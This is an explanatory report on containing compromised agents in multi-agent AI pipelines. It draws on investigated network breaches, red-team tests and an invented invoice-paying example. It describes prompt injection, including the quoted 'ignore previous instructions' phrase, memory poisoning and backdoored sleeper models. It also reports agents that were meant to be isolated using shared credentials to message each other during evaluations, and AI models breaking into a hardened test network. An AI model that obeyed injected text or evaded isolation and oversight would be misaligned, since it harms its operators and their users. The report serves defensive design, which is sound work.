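# Segmenting multi-agent AI systems to contain a compromised component

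## What segmentation means, and how an AI agent gets compromised

Segmentation means dividing a computer system into parts that can reach one another only in limited, enforced ways, so that a break-in at one part does not give an attacker access to the rest. The practice comes from network security, where the parts are groups of machines, but it now also matters for systems built from AI agents. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as reading mail, querying a database or sending a payment. Developers connect agents into pipelines in which they pass work to one another, and an attacker who takes over one agent may be able to use it to steer the others.

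### From the flat network to zero trust

A segment is a group of components that may interact freely with each other but only in limited ways with anything outside. A boundary is the enforced limit between two segments, such as a firewall rule, a credential check or a restriction on message format. Engineers call a network with no internal boundaries "flat".

Ireland's public health service, the HSE, ran a mostly flat network because it gave staff easy access to the applications they needed, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board. On 18 March 2021 an employee opened a malicious Excel file from an email, infecting the workstation. From there the attacker took over many accounts with administrator privileges, compromised the HSE's servers for the first time on 7 May, and got into seven hospitals between 8 and 12 May. The attacker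 released ransomware on 14 May, and the HSE switched off all its IT systems. PwC attributed the scale of the damage to the flat design together with a complex, unmapped set of administrator permissions.

The intruder's progress from that first workstation to the hospitals is called lateral movement. MITRE, which publishes a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that intruders may bring their own remote-access tools or use legitimate credentials with the software already on the machines, which is harder to spot.

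Segmentation can be coarse or fine. NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) illustrates the difference with an office. Under macrosegmentation, an employee in the IT department cannot enter the accounting department's part of the network. Under microsegmentation, two employees in the same department cannot open each other's resources unless their work requires it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives a similar example for machines in *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025). A data centre that used to keep all its servers in one segment now lets each server communicate only with the servers it needs for its job. CISA adds that a boundary can also sit outside the network, in an operating system, a database or an application. This is useful for agents because a whole pipeline may run on one machine, where a network firewall cannot separate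 them.

Zero trust sets the checks a component must pass before it crosses a boundary. John Kindervag coined the term at the research firm Forrester. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) gives the US government's reference definition, in which no user or device is trusted merely because of its place on the network, and the designer assumes that an attacker is already inside. Zero trust therefore denies internal traffic by default, where the older habit was to allow it, and checks each request. In CISA's account, an enforcement point stops each request for a protected resource and passes it to a decision point. The decision point applies written rules to information about the user, the device and the connection, and the enforcement point then opens or refuses the connection. The counterpart in an agent pipeline is a policy check, which is ordinary code that runs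 outside any model and uses fixed rules to decide whether a requested action is allowed.

### What an agent pipeline consists of

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and keeps no record between calls. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes how a loop of ordinary code turns the model into an agent. The loop calls the model, carries out the tool call the model outputs, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The agent's short-term memory is the text the model receives on each call. Its long-term memory is a database or set of files that persists between tasks, from which the loop fetches whatever looks relevant.

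A pipeline adds an orchestrator, the agent or program that assigns work to the other agents. It also adds messages that carry instructions and results, and often a memory store that several agents read and write. Each agent needs credentials. In a cloud deployment, these usually take the form of an execution role, the set of cloud permissions under which the agent runs.

One invented example, a pipeline that pays a company's invoices, will serve to make the design choices concrete. It has six agents.

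| Agent | Task | What the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Assigns each step and passes results along | Messages to and from the other five |
| Mail reader | Opens suppliers' emails and extracts the invoice details | The invoice mailbox |
| Web researcher | Looks up the supplier online | Access to public websites |
| Ledger clerk | Matches the invoice to a purchase order and records it | The accounting database |
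| Reviewer | Compares the invoice, the order and the research, then approves or rejects | The assembled record |
| Payer | Sends the money | The bank's payment interface |

At the start, the six agents write to each other in free text and share one memory store and one execution role. This design is the agent equivalent of a flat network. A developer in a hurry might well build it this way, since a single role means only one set of permissions to get right.

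The blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or trigger after compromising one component. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an agent's blast radius depends on its credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools, tokens that others have delegated to it, and services that will act on its behalf. A warning in the agent's prompt changes none of these. The mail reader needs access to only one mailbox, but its execution role also covers the ledger and the bank.

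### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent is compromised when it serves an attacker's aims or otherwise acts against its operator's instructions, whatever the cause. The cause security researchers discuss most is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model treats this as an instruction.

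Language models are vulnerable because they receive the operator's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text, and predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. Databases once had a problem that looks similar, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers solved it with queries that keep data separate from commands, so the database never runs the data. David C thinks language models may never have a comparable fix. Training a model to rank its operator's instructions above a document's, or marking the document as data, makes an attack harder but not impossible. In the invoice pipeline, the mail reader and the web researcher are the obvious targets because they read text written by strangers.

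Poisoned memory and documents can delay an attack's effects. An attacker may plant a record that does nothing until a later request retrieves it, as Wibowo and Polyzos describe, or may manipulate the search step so that a harmless request fetches it. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the danger as a sequence of three events: attacker-influenced text enters a file or memory, a model later reads it, and that model then takes a high-risk action. Conventional access control treats writing as the threat to a system's integrity and reading as a threat to secrecy. They argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing for an agent, because the text changes how the agent chooses its next action. If an email causes the mail reader to save a false note about a supplier's bank account on Monday, the payer may act on that note on Thursday.

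Attackers also tamper with the software around the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) collects documented cases. In one, an attacker used a compromised build credential to insert a destructive instruction into an official release of the extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. In another, malware in Nx, a software package for programmers, started the coding agents already installed on victims' machines and used them to search for sensitive files. A compromised agent can also tamper with another agent. *Parallax* (2026) cites a case in which a hijacked GitHub Copilot wrote malicious instructions into the configuration files of Claude Code, another coding agent.

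Sometimes the model itself misbehaves, and somebody may have trained it to. The Sleeper Agents experiment, which the same threat analysis reviews, found that a model trained to write insecure code on a trigger could keep doing so after standard safety training. How many released models carry anything like this is unknown. A model can also misbehave without an outsider's involvement. *Airlock* (2026) recounts that during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, agents that the company meant to isolate from one another used shared package-repository credentials, which they legitimately held, to exchange messages. Other failures are plain error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* relays a practitioner's account of an agent whose one credential worked on both the primary data and the recovery data, which were separate only in the operator's mind.

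Most of these differences matter little for containment. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning to one structural cause, a loss of isolation at some boundary. However the mail reader was compromised, the damage it can do depends on its credentials, its tools and the agents that act on its messages. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out security testing, takes this approach furthest. Its design assumes that a determined attacker will eventually run any code they like in the worker agent's environment, and the rest of the system is built so that the host machine and the wider infrastructure survive. The design keeps preventive defences but does not depend on them.

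The equivalence holds only if the trouble starts in one agent. If all six agents run on the same model or install the same package, a single fault can compromise both the reviewer and the payer, and a boundary between them protects much less. Tampered software can also do more than injected text. An injected instruction has to work through the tools the agent already has, whereas malicious code in the agent's process can read its credentials directly and skip any check running in that process. Poisoned memory survives a restart that would clear an injected prompt.

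### The confused deputy

An attacker can misuse an agent without compromising it. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story he called nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so staff gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

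A confused deputy is a component with legitimate authority that a less privileged one tricks into misusing it. In Hardy's example, a compiler drew authority from both its own licence and its user, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy found problems with each of the obvious fixes. Having the compiler refuse the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and barring the whole directory would block people with a right to write there. The rules for opening a file had by then grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user who may not write to the billing file then has no token for it to give the compiler.

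The payer is this kind of deputy because it alone has good reason to move money, and every other agent can send it text. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's compiler was different because a redesign could fix it. A capability can narrow what the payer can access, but within those limits the model still decides what to do by reading text that other parties wrote.

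### When a permitted message is the attack

The analogy with networks becomes weaker here. A firewall decides whether a message may pass. In a pipeline, the ledger clerk is supposed to receive messages from the mail reader, so the boundary has to let a message through even though its content may be harmful. Jing and colleagues point out that a message between agents can carry control as well as information. *Airlock* describes how one agent's faulty output spreads across tasks and machines as a result, without any later agent exceeding its own permissions.

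The contrast is not absolute, because the Excel file that infected the Irish workstation also arrived as ordinary mail. Inspecting the content is not an easy solution either. "Ignore previous instructions" can be rephrased in endless ways, and David C warns against filters that search for known bad phrases.

A formal result helps to locate the gap. *Bounded Agents* (2026) considers a chain in which each agent delegates to the next. In simplified notation, the maximum blast radius of agent *i* is

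BR(*i*) = R(*i*) ∩ { r : b(r) ≤ B(*i*) }

Here R(*i*) is the set of resources within the agent's permitted scope, b(r) is a damage score between 0 and 1 that the infrastructure assigns to each resource, and B(*i*) is the agent's remaining damage budget. Suppose reading the ledger scores 0.1 and sending a payment scores 0.8. An agent with both in scope and a remaining budget of 0.3 can read the ledger but can't send a payment. If no delegation step widens the scope or increases the remaining budget, BR(*i*) always lies inside BR(*i* − 1). A compromised sub-agent is therefore confined to the scope and budget at its own position.

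That guarantees limits on what the sub-agent can do under its own authority, but not on what an agent with more access does after reading the sub-agent's report. In Zha and Wang's experiments, capability-based access control was not enough because the attack used only authorised permissions.

According to a rule of thumb that David C passes on from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model that processes text from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. Under this rule, the mail reader in the invoice pipeline loses access to the bank and the ledger, since no company would give an unknown supplier access to either. Taken literally, the rule also stops the payer from paying, because a supplier's words reach it through the other agents. The payer can keep its privileges only if something along the way removes the supplier's prose and passes on only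 an amount, a date and an account number. Somebody still has to check that the account number is right.

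## How intruders crossed internal boundaries in investigated breaches

Few organisations publish what happened inside their networks after a break-in, but public accounts exist for four large breaches: Target, the US retailer, in 2013; Equifax, a credit bureau, in 2017; Ireland's health service, the HSE, in 2021; and Microsoft in 2023 and 2024. Each intruder started somewhere minor, such as a contractor's billing login or an old test account, and reached shop tills, credit files, hospital servers or executives' email.

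The intruders used five kinds of routes, though one intruder often used two or three. The investigations differ in quality. Senate staff reconstructed the Target breach largely from press reports, House staff had Equifax's own documents, and Microsoft investigated its own breach.

### Credentials that work on both sides

Many internal boundaries only check for a password, so an intruder with a valid one can cross them. Equifax relied on such checks. Republican staff of the US House Oversight Committee investigated the breach for 14 months, according to the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). They reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents, interviewed three former employees who had worked directly in IT, and met with Mandiant, the forensic firm that had investigated the breach.

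The staff found that the intruders got into Equifax's systems in May 2017 through a web portal where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. The portal ran on Apache Struts, a common framework for web applications, and Equifax had not installed a security fix that had been available for two months. The portal needed only three databases, but the network did not restrict it to those three. The intruders then found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which gave them access to 48 databases unrelated to the portal. They ran about 9,000 queries, and the breach exposed personal data on some 148 million people.

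Either of two missing boundaries would probably have blocked this route. A firewall rule that let the portal contact only its three databases would have made the other passwords useless from the portal. If Equifax had stored the passwords out of the portal's reach, the intruders could have connected to 48 databases but not logged in to them.

The intrusion lasted 76 days. A device that should have inspected the portal's encrypted traffic had been inactive for 19 months because a security certificate had expired. Staff noticed suspicious traffic once they renewed the certificate.

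Forgotten credentials are as useful to an intruder as carelessly stored ones. In 2023, an intruder entered Cloudflare's systems with credentials that the company had failed to replace after a breach at a supplier.

### Administration systems that span segments

Administrators have to install software and repair faults everywhere, so their accounts and tools work across boundaries that stop ordinary staff. At the HSE, such accounts helped the intruder get from one workstation to seven hospitals. Six were voluntary hospitals, which are separate legal entities with their own IT teams, but administrators' permissions crossed the boundary between them and the HSE in ways that nobody had mapped.

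PwC found that organisations on the national health network had varying freedom to make their own IT decisions, and that there was no common minimum security standard for joining the network. About 350 IT staff at the HSE managed more than 4,500 servers and 70,000 other devices. The workstation where the attack began had gone more than a year without an antivirus update. From there, the intruder used simple, well-known techniques to move around the network. HSE managers told PwC that the ransomware encrypted 80% of the IT environment, but PwC did not independently verify this figure.

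The damage could have been worse if the ransomware had spread by itself, which PwC notes it did not. Two earlier pieces of malware, WannaCry and NotPetya, had used a software exploit to copy themselves from machine to machine. Ransomware with that ability might have crossed between organisations without an administrator's account, and PwC thought it could have reached medical devices.

An administration tool may also have helped the intruders at Target move through the network. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) relays a theory from the journalist Brian Krebs and the security firm Dell SecureWorks that the intruders used a default account that came with IT management software from the company BMC. Nobody had established how they would have found the account's password. Dell SecureWorks' analysis of a malware sample provides stronger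 evidence that the intruders disguised the program that carried stolen data out of the network as a legitimate BMC product. They presumably did this because staff would expect to see one on a server.

### Connections permitted for business reasons

Companies also open boundaries on purpose. Fazio Mechanical, a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, had remote access to Target's network to send bills, submit contracts and manage projects. Intruders stole Fazio's login with malware sent by email at least two months before the breach at Target began. A former vendor manager at Target said the company rarely asked low-level contractors for more than a password.

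The stolen login probably gave the intruders access to an external billing system, which was not part of the payment network. A former member of Target's security team thought this system was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. The Senate staff, who wrote before Target had finished its own forensic examination, could not determine how the intruders got from there to the tills.

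The Irish case documents a permitted connection more fully. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, describes how the Department of Health and several hospitals ran their own domains, each a set of accounts and machines under one login system. Each domain had a "trust" with the HSE's domain, which let a user who had logged in on one side use services on the other without logging in again. The trusts were set up so that clinical staff in the voluntary hospitals could access national patient data.

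It also helped the intruder get into the networks of the Department of Health and Beaumont Hospital in Dublin. With a trust of this kind, one domain accepts users whom the other has authenticated, so an intruder who has taken over an account in one domain appears in the second as an authenticated user.

Neither the Department nor Beaumont suffered widespread encryption, and the auditor credits their monitoring. The intruder entered the Department's network on 11 May 2021. Two days later the Department's monitoring provider reported two pieces of malware, and the Department brought in outside help and installed a security tool the same day. When the intruder tried to launch the ransomware on 14 May, the tool prevented further damage. Beaumont's monitoring also raised an alert, and the hospital blocked access to its systems before the ransomware ran on the HSE's network.

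The HSE also had warnings, but none led it to open an investigation. One hospital found malicious activity on 10 May, Beaumont passed on its alerts on 12 May, and the HSE's antivirus provider emailed about unhandled threats on 13 May. The HSE monitored its antivirus system from 8 am to 6 pm and had staff on call at other times. The intruder launched the ransomware outside those monitoring hours, at 1 am.

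A breach can also disrupt organisations that the intruder never enters, if they rely on a permitted connection to the breached network. Some voluntary hospitals found their local systems largely untouched but lost access to the national systems when the HSE shut its network down. Others depended on a main clinical system that the HSE hosted. Five centres stopped radiation treatment in the days after the attack, and hospital staff could not retrieve patients' earlier scans from the national imaging system. An estimate of blast radius that counts only the machines an intruder can log in to would miss these disruptions.

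The HSE took 130 days to contain the breach and restore its systems. The auditor cites an IBM survey of 550 organisations in which the average was 70 days. The HSE spent €51 million because of the attack in 2021, not counting the voluntary hospitals' costs or much of the staff time.

### Forgotten test systems

Engineers separate test systems from production systems so that mistakes do no harm, but they tend to neglect the test systems afterward. In January 2024, Microsoft described a breach that resulted from such neglect. The intruder was a group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

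The boundary in this case lay between two tenants, which are separate directories of accounts and permissions in Microsoft's cloud. In late November 2023 the group tried common passwords on accounts in an old test tenant, making few attempts on each to avoid setting off alarms. It got into one account that did not require a second login factor and used it to take control of an old test application, which still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate tenant.

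For the rest of the attack, the group used the permission system much as an administrator would. It created more applications and a new user account to approve them in the corporate tenant. It then used the old test application to give them permission to open mailboxes in the company's email service, and read the email of senior executives and of staff in the cybersecurity and legal departments. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024. In March the company reported that the group had since used information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems.

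Stricter login rules for Microsoft's employees would not have blocked this crossing, because the group used an application's permissions rather than a person's password. The test tenant's access to the corporate tenant made it dangerous whether or not it held valuable data. It could easily have been left off a list of the company's most sensitive systems, but it would have appeared on a list of everything with access to the corporate tenant. Microsoft is the main source for this sequence of events, but it had little reason to invent an account that makes its management of its own systems look so poor.

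### Divisions that existed only on paper

Target's documents described a boundary around its payment network. The company told investors that in autumn 2013 an independent assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant with the relevant standards. Its chief financial officer testified that Target had firewalls, malware and intrusion detection, and data loss prevention tools.

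Intruders first entered Target's network on 12 November, according to press reports that the Senate Commerce Committee collected. They tested their malware on a small number of tills between 15 and 28 November and had infected most tills by 30 November. The malware copied card details from each till's memory while they were briefly unencrypted. Other programs moved the data to servers inside Target and then out to the internet. The intruders took details of 40 million payment cards. They also took personal information on up to 70 million customers, by a route that public reports did not explain.

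A test that Target commissioned days after the breach became public gives better evidence about the boundary. The news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the confidential results. Verizon consultants worked inside the network from 21 December 2013 to 1 March 2014 and found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the tills. In one instance, they took over a deli counter scale and used it to communicate directly with the tills in a different store.

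The consultants had many other ways to move through the network. Several servers held a file of valid network credentials, much like the one at Equifax. Some database servers had weak administrator passwords and some web servers still had the default one, which the consultants used to work their way up to control of the whole domain. Within a week they had cracked 472,308 of the 547,470 passwords they collected, or 86%.

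The test shows what an intruder could have done in that network, but it doesn't establish what the thieves did. Target would neither confirm nor deny that the documents were authentic. Still, the testers tried the connections themselves, and their finding fits the Senate staff's conclusion that the company had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems.

Verizon also tested the network from outside in February 2014 and found some vulnerabilities, but could not get into any of the systems. Target had made improvements by then, so the two tests are not directly comparable. They still illustrate how a company can have decent external defenses and almost no internal ones. Assessing the payment systems alone cannot establish that the rest of the network is unable to reach them. Testers have to try reaching them from elsewhere in the network, such as from a device at the deli counter.

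### How common these routes are, and how fast

A defender cannot tell from four famous cases which route to expect, but security firms publish figures drawn from many more intrusions. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2026 that identity weaknesses played a material part in almost 90% of its investigations. Credentials or permissions also featured in all four cases above. But "identity weakness" is a broad label that could cover Equifax's password file, the HSE's unmapped administrator permissions and Microsoft's old test application. A weakness can also be material to an intrusion without being its only cause or letting the intruder cross an internal boundary.

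CrowdStrike, another security company, measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to a second. In its 2026 report, the average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. The intervals recorded in the older cases were much longer. At the HSE, 50 days passed between the infection of the workstation and the first compromise of a server, and at Target, at least three days passed between entry and the first infected tills. These intervals are not exactly breakout times, because an intruder may have moved to a less important machine sooner.

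The average breakout time is biased because it leaves out intruders who never get past the first machine, including those stopped by a boundary. The figures therefore measure how fast intruders move when they succeed, but not how often segmentation stops them. Both firms also see mainly their own clients, and both sell defences against the problems they report.

Even so, intruders' speed matters for design. The Department of Health had about a day between its provider's alert and the attempt to launch the ransomware, and used it well. Against an intruder moving at the average pace CrowdStrike reported, a defender has less than half an hour to read an alert, believe it and disconnect something. At the fastest recorded pace, only a boundary already in place would help.

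### The same routes in an agent pipeline

All five routes have counterparts in the invoice pipeline, and a developer could create most of them without writing any faulty code.

| Route | Counterpart in the invoice pipeline |
|---|---|
| Credentials that work on both sides | The mail reader shares an execution role with the payer, so whoever hijacks it can reach the bank. |
| Administration systems that span segments | The tool that configures all six agents can rewrite the instructions of any of them. |
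| Connections permitted for business reasons | The ledger clerk has to accept the mail reader's messages, including false ones. |
| Forgotten test systems | A trial version of the payer is still running and still holds a working bank credential. |
| Divisions that exist only on paper | The mail reader's prompt forbids it to open the ledger, but its permissions allow it. |

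## Which boundaries stopped an intruder

Successful boundaries leave fewer public records than failed ones, because officials rarely investigate an intrusion that was stopped. Most of the evidence comes from companies that chose to describe their own near misses. The rest comes from government testers who break into networks with permission and from two controlled experiments.

### Cloudflare, November 2023

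Cloudflare carries and protects web traffic for other companies. In November 2023, an intruder entered its systems using credentials that came from a breach at Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker got into Okta's customer support system and took a login token from a support ticket that a Cloudflare employee had created. Cloudflare caught the attacker using the token on 18 October, more than 24 hours before Okta sent a warning.

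Cloudflare then tried to replace the thousands of credentials that the Okta breach had exposed but missed four, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, the company's own account. The four were an access token and three service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people. Staff had left them unchanged in the mistaken belief that nothing used them. The token gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, which held its internal wiki, bug tracker and source code. One account had administrator rights over the bug tracker, another could access the source code, and the third belonged to a separate cloud environment that ran an app marketplace.

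The intruder began probing on 14 November. Attempts to log in to Cloudflare's Okta system and dashboard failed. The intruder did get into the marketplace account but could go no further, because Cloudflare had cut the marketplace environment off from its global network and customer data.

The Atlassian credentials were far more useful to the intruder. Over the next week the intruder searched the wiki for terms such as "remote access" and "token", and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages and 36 of about two million bug tickets. They also created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's. On 22 November the intruder used the administrator rights to install a remote-control tool on the Atlassian server. Over the following day they viewed 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories and made archives of 76. Cloudflare could not tell whether those archives had left its network, so it assumed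 they had.

Cloudflare's logs show that the intruder tried to get from the Atlassian server into its internal metrics, network configuration, build system, alerting and release management, and failed each time. Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys, which are small devices a person must have in hand to log in, but they do not say which control blocked which attempt. Hardware keys could not have protected the four missed credentials, because a program cannot press a button on a key. AI agents log in the way programs do, so a hardware key would help in the invoice pipeline only at a step where a person approves something.

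The intruder also tried to reach a console server at a new data centre in São Paulo that was not yet in use. The network's access list should have prevented the attempt, but nobody had put the relevant rule into force. Something else denied access, though Cloudflare's account does not specify what. If the access list had been the only barrier, the intruder would probably have reached a machine with access to the whole site. Cloudflare later sent the site's equipment back to the manufacturers, who examined it and found nothing, and replaced the hardware anyway.

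These boundaries held for nine days before anyone knew there was an intruder. On 23 November the intruder added one of the stolen service accounts to an administrators' group, which set off an automatic alert two minutes later. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert, a little longer than the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports for criminal intrusions. The delay seems to have done little harm because the intruder had already failed to get into the most important systems.

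Cloudflare still had a lot of work to do after containing the intruder, who had read about how the company manages its network, backups and logins. Cloudflare feared that this knowledge would help the intruder return, so it replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, rebooted every machine in its global network and physically separated its test systems. This work was the company's highest priority for over a month.

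### A stolen token that worked from only a few addresses

Two years later, in August 2025, Okta faced a breach at one of its own suppliers. Attackers stole tokens from Salesloft Drift, a marketing chatbot that connects to its customers' sales databases and other software. By Okta's count, they used the tokens to get into important business applications at more than 700 organisations.

Okta was also a Drift customer. Its report *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says the company found evidence in its logs of attempts to open its Salesforce database with a stolen Drift token. The attempts failed because they came from a network address that Okta had not approved. Okta's security chief described them to CyberScoop as a "short burst of attempts".

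A token of this kind normally works for whoever presents it, but Okta also restricted where requests could come from. This was practical for Drift because a program usually connects from a fairly fixed set of addresses, and Drift had published its own in advance. Employees move around, so Okta had to route their connections through a private network with known exit addresses. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), the company's controls also protected it that autumn when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier.

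An attacker who controls the supplier's own machines can get around the restriction by sending requests from an approved address. Okta also recommends tying each token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so that a copy is useless on another machine. Even then, an attacker who takes over the program can use its token. In the invoice pipeline, if the bank accepted the payer's credential only from the payer's own address, a hijacked mail reader couldn't use a stolen copy, but it could still prompt the payer to send the money.

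The Drift thefts come close to a natural comparison, because many organisations faced the same attackers with the same kind of stolen token at about the same time. One victim, the security company Zscaler, lost customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. But the comparison is only suggestive, since Okta does not report how many of the 700 victims had also restricted addresses. Okta acknowledges that it can't apply the restriction everywhere, because many software suppliers do not offer it.

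### Intruders who stayed in one network

In late December 2023, a group that investigators linked to China broke into NERVE, a network that MITRE uses for research and prototyping. The group exploited two previously unknown flaws in MITRE's remote-access software. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) describes how the group bypassed the second login factor by hijacking the sessions of users who had already logged in, and used an administrator's account to take control of the system that ran NERVE's virtual machines.

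Any divisions between those virtual machines then offered little protection. The intruder created new virtual machines directly on the underlying hosts, so they did not appear in the central management console. Each new machine had one connection to the internet and another to NERVE's core administrative subnets. Agents that run in separate virtual machines on one host face a similar danger, because whoever controls the host can connect those machines.

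The intruder apparently did not get beyond NERVE into MITRE's enterprise network. SecurityWeek, citing MITRE, reports that the group tried to move to other resources from mid-February to mid-March 2024 and failed. Crumpton and Clancy describe no activity outside NERVE. They do not name the control that kept the intruder out. It could have been a firewall, separate credentials or the lack of any connection.

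MITRE's summary of a *Dark Reading* article describes a similar case. The hacking group Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small utility, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, but segmentation kept it away from the network that runs physical equipment. Such boundaries do not always stop an intruder. At another critical infrastructure organisation, CISA testers compromised a dashboard used to operate equipment (CISA, 2024).

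### What stopped CISA's testers, and what did not

Red teams attack an organisation with its agreement and then describe both their failures and their successes, so CISA's reports are more balanced than a victim's account. The most useful report covers a large federal agency, which CISA (2024) tested over about eight months in 2023.

The testers entered through an unpatched web server in a part of the network that ran the operating system Solaris. They found an administrator account's scrambled password in an old backup file and cracked it using a common word list. Most of the Solaris servers had the same local accounts, so this password worked on many of them. A few servers had a different password, so the testers couldn't get administrator access to them this way. They then captured the password of the account that ran the agency's own security scans, and that password worked everywhere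 in the Solaris section.

The testers then got stuck because they had no credentials for the Windows part of the network. Only the separate logins stopped them, since internal servers could connect to almost any machine in the Windows domain. CISA thought a real attacker could probably have crossed by guessing passwords for long enough, as several Windows service accounts had weak ones. The testers instead sent phishing emails, and one employee opened the malicious file. Once they had Windows credentials, they confirmed that they could move between the two parts of the network unnoticed.

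Inside the Windows network, several more controls worked until the testers found an exception:

| Control | What it blocked | How the testers got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity management system | Reuse of stolen password hashes and login tickets | Some accounts were not enrolled in it, and two powerful ones had passwords in a file on an open share |
| Separate access machines for different kinds of administrator | Movement from workstation administration to server administration | Server and domain administrators sometimes shared a machine, so the testers stole a domain administrator's session there |
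| Limited privileges on a cracked account at a partner agency | Movement into that partner's systems | A second partner had a more powerful account with a weak password |

A developer could easily create a similar exception in the invoice pipeline. Giving each of the six agents its own execution role achieves little if the old shared role still works and its credentials remain in a configuration file.

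IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) summarises CISA's most recent assessments, in which CISA's testers attacked two organisations at the same time with nearly the same methods. At a water utility, staff caught the first malicious file and took three sets of affected machines off the network within 20 minutes. At a government services body, nobody responded, and the testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them. The testers still eventually took full control of the Windows domain at both organisations, so disconnecting machines quickly did not make up for weak boundaries.

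At the government services body, the weak point was the system that issued credentials. The domain let ordinary users register new computers, and a badly configured certificate service let any user request a certificate in someone else's name. The testers requested certificates for privileged accounts and used them to take over the domain. Any boundary that relied on those certificates could have let the testers through even if it worked as designed.

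Physical distance did not reliably stop intruders either. In an earlier assessment of a large organisation with mature defences, a CISA team (2023) moved between several geographically separate sites.

### Two controlled tests

An experiment can repeat the same intrusion, which is impossible with a real breach. *Implementing Micro-Segmentation in a Legacy Enterprise Lab Network* (Ankrah, 2026) compared three versions of a laboratory network that imitated an older company network, with a login directory, file storage, a web server layer and a database layer. The first version was flat. The second allowed only the connections each service needed. The third also took account of users' identities and roles, and restricted the routes administrators use.

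Ankrah measured how many connections each version allowed, how many machines an intruder could reach, how many steps it took to reach them, and how long it took to contain unauthorised attempts after they were observed. Segmentation substantially reduced what an intruder could reach and shortened containment time, with a manageable loss of network performance. Ankrah also counted the rules and rule changes that each version required, which matters because a company may abandon a scheme that is too much work to maintain.

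The drop in reachable machines is almost guaranteed, because a list of permitted connections blocks all others. Faster containment is more informative, but neither measure shows how a determined intruder would use the connections that remain. In the invoice pipeline, six agents that can all message one another have 30 one-way connections. If each may exchange messages only with the orchestrator, 10 remain, and the mail reader can contact one agent directly instead of five. A false invoice can still get from the mail reader to the payer in two steps, through the orchestrator, even though the design looks much safer by these measures.

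By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an experiment with a capable attacker and only one network design. Its simulated company network, Zero Energy, has three separate Windows environments, for corporate work, management and research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The defences included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that monitored each machine for malicious activity.

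AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models beat the network in every completed run without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and that an unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth. The models started with a machine on the network but no login to any of the three environments. They had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research environment, and AISI had not planted a route for them to find.

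The attack was also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. Progress had been quick. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Several conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. No person or AI responded to alerts. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, because it let them fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

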